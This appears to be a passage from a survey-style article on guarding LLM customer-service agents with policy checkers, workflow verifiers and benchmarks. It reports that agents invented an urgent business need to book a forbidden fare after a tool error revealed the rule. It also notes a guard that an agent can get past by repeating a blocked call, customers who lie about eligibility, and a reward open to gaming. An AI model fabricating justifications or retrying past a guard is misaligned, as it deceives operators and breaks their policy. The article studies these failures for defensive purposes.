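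On MANTRA, changing Llama 3.1's token probabilities worked better than giving it advice. Its score on Operations rose from 6% to 21% with advice and to 38% with changed probabilities. Advice worked better on banking tasks from another benchmark, where Llama scored 0% alone, 43% with changed probabilities and 76% with advice. A builder who can use both methods therefore has reason to test each on the actual task.

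### Following a whole conversation

MENTOR checks only tool calls, so it cannot enforce rules about what an agent tells a customer. For example, an agent can break the telecom company's overdue-bill procedure by skipping a required message before it makes any call that a guard would check.

Kang and colleagues prove that even a perfect checker can guarantee a valid sequence only if it acts before every step at which the agent could first leave the procedure. Their system, PolicyGuide, acts more often than a guard that checks tool calls but does not fully meet this condition. A language model first turns the company's policy into a workflow graph. After each customer message, a second language model, the verifier, reads the conversation and moves forward through the graph until it reaches an unmet requirement. It then sends the agent instructions for the next step. The verifier accepts facts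 about the account only if a tool result confirms them, but the customer's messages are enough to show consent.

Ordinary program code stores the position in the graph and intercepts the first unauthorized attempt to change the company's records after each customer message. It does not intercept a second attempt before the next message, so an agent that ignores the advice and immediately repeats the call will succeed.

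Kang and colleagues ran each customer-service task four times. The share of tasks on which all four runs succeeded rose from 42% to 62% on average across an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. Most of the gain came from the telecom tasks, where the share rose from 19% to 61%. The retail gain was not statistically significant. This pattern is consistent with the telecom company having far more rules about the order of actions. The verifier cost about $0.40 per conversation.

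Both the graph and the separate verifier contributed to the agent's scores. When the agent had the graph in its instructions but had to track its own position without a verifier, its score on a smaller set of retail tasks fell from 58% to 35%. When the verifier had the policy text but no graph, the telecom score was 35%, compared with 68% for the full system.

The remaining telecom failures show how hard it is to handle a rare but necessary action. PolicyGuide failed in 18 of 160 runs on this smaller set. In ten, the verifier transferred the case too early, and in the other eight, the agent did not make a necessary transfer. *EBuddy* (2026), which guides people and machines through industrial work, has a feature that could make such transfers easier to represent. Experts can define "jump states" that, like the escalation option suggested earlier, are available from every point in the workflow.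 The workflow then resumes where it left off.

MENTOR and PolicyGuide both use language models to derive their rules from a manual. MENTOR applies its rules with fixed logic, so the same facts always produce the same verdict, but it covers only tool calls. PolicyGuide also covers the conversation, but its verifier can misjudge it. *SecureGARD* (2026) is closer to MENTOR. It groups equivalent calls from different tools under one action, so a rule about payments, for example, could apply to every tool that sends money. Fixed rules then classify each call as ready, waiting or forbidden. The "waiting" category is useful because it separates a refund that needs verification first from one that the agent must never make.

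### Correct steps with false content

An agent can take every step in the right order and still enter false information. In the experimental version of the travel task, business class on a short flight requires an urgent business need. When unshielded agents tried to book it, the booking tool rejected the call and returned a message that included this requirement. The agents often then invented an urgent need. A rule that only checks whether the "reason" field contains text would accept the booking.

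MENTOR compares the reason with the user's original request, which the agent can't change. It also reduces the agent's incentive to invent a reason by suggesting an economy seat before the booking tool can reveal the exception. In one run, the agent invented a reason anyway, and the shield blocked the call.

Customers can also supply false information. In a test by Kang and colleagues, simulated airline customers made false claims about their eligibility to persuade the agent to make forbidden changes. They succeeded in 20% of attempts against the unguarded agent and 8.7% against PolicyGuide, which required confirmation from the airline's records.

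Benchmarks can miss these errors. Anand and colleagues found that SOP-Bench, which tests whether agents follow operating procedures, does not check the arguments of tool calls. In one set of tasks, the agent had to look up facts such as a patient's insurance status and pass the results to a registration tool. The simulated tool returned the correct stored answer for that patient regardless of its inputs. In 68% of the Qwen3 runs that the benchmark counted as successful, the inputs did not match the lookup results. With the shield, which required them to match, no successful run had a mismatch.

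Other benchmarks check the result but not the procedure. Kang and colleagues wrote a separate checklist for the telecom tasks and applied it to 160 runs of each system. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| System | Runs with the right result | Runs that also followed the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 79 | 28 |
| Guard on tool calls | 88 | 21 |
| PolicyGuide | 142 | 90 |

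With the guard on tool calls, the agent produced more correct results than it did alone, but it followed the whole procedure in fewer runs. A builder who compared only results would have chosen the guard without noticing the drop in compliance. Even with PolicyGuide, 52 of the 142 apparent successes broke at least one rule on the checklist.

The same weakness can enter training through the reward. Su and colleagues reward a pipeline for how many of a reference pipeline's node types it contains. The score ranges from two thirds for a pipeline with none of them to 1 for a pipeline with all of them. The reward does not penalize extra nodes or compare the connections with the reference, so a model could earn full reward for a valid pipeline that does the wrong thing. Su and colleagues do not report that their model exploited this, but on the "creative" tasks 95% of its pipelines ran and only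 42.5% did what the user had asked.

### When the rules are wrong or out of date

An error in translation can block a correct call in every run. The MANTRA results may show this. GPT-5.4 mini solved 41 of the 43 Sneaky Sasquatch tasks at least once in five runs without a shield, but 37 with it, even though the shield made the agent more consistent overall. Chance may explain part of the drop, since an agent that solves a task in 20% of runs has a 33% chance of failing it in all five. A builder should still read the blocked calls in every task that the agent solves only without the shield, because a wrong rule would show up there.

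The quality of the rules depended on which model translated the manual. On Operations, Qwen3 succeeded in all three runs on 64% of tasks with rules written by Claude Opus 5, and on 34% with rules written by Claude Sonnet. On the retail tasks, Sonnet's rules did slightly better than Opus's, so a model that translates one manual well may not do the same for another.

Errors in reading the conversation can be worse. With GPT-4.1 as the labeler, Qwen3 succeeded in all three runs on 80% of the Sneaky Sasquatch tasks. With each of five open models as the labeler, the figure was between 2% and 7%. Without a shield, Qwen3 passed a harder test, succeeding in all five runs, on 33% of these tasks, so correct rules with a poor labeler were much worse than no shield. Anand and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate GPT-4.1's labels. With that model as the labeler, the figure was 68%.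 On retail tasks, the choice of labeler made little difference.

Procedures also change after the builder has translated them. MENTOR stores the manual sentence behind each rule, which makes it easier to find the rules that a new edition affects. *SecureGARD* lets a language model propose new rules from evidence but does not let it change the rule base directly. It seems sensible for any company to divide the work this way and have someone who knows the policy approve the proposals. Kang and colleagues likewise recommend that policy owners review generated workflows, which may contain restrictions the policy never imposed.

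Cases that are open when the rules change need separate handling. Suppose the refund shop starts requiring a manager's approval for refunds above €500. A case that has already passed the check may be at a position that no longer exists in the new graph, or at one that now permits a refund without the approval. The shop can finish such cases under the old rules if those are still acceptable. Otherwise, the program should replay each case's recorded steps through the new graph and request whatever is missing. This requires the full history of the case, because the old workflow state contains only the facts that the old rules needed.
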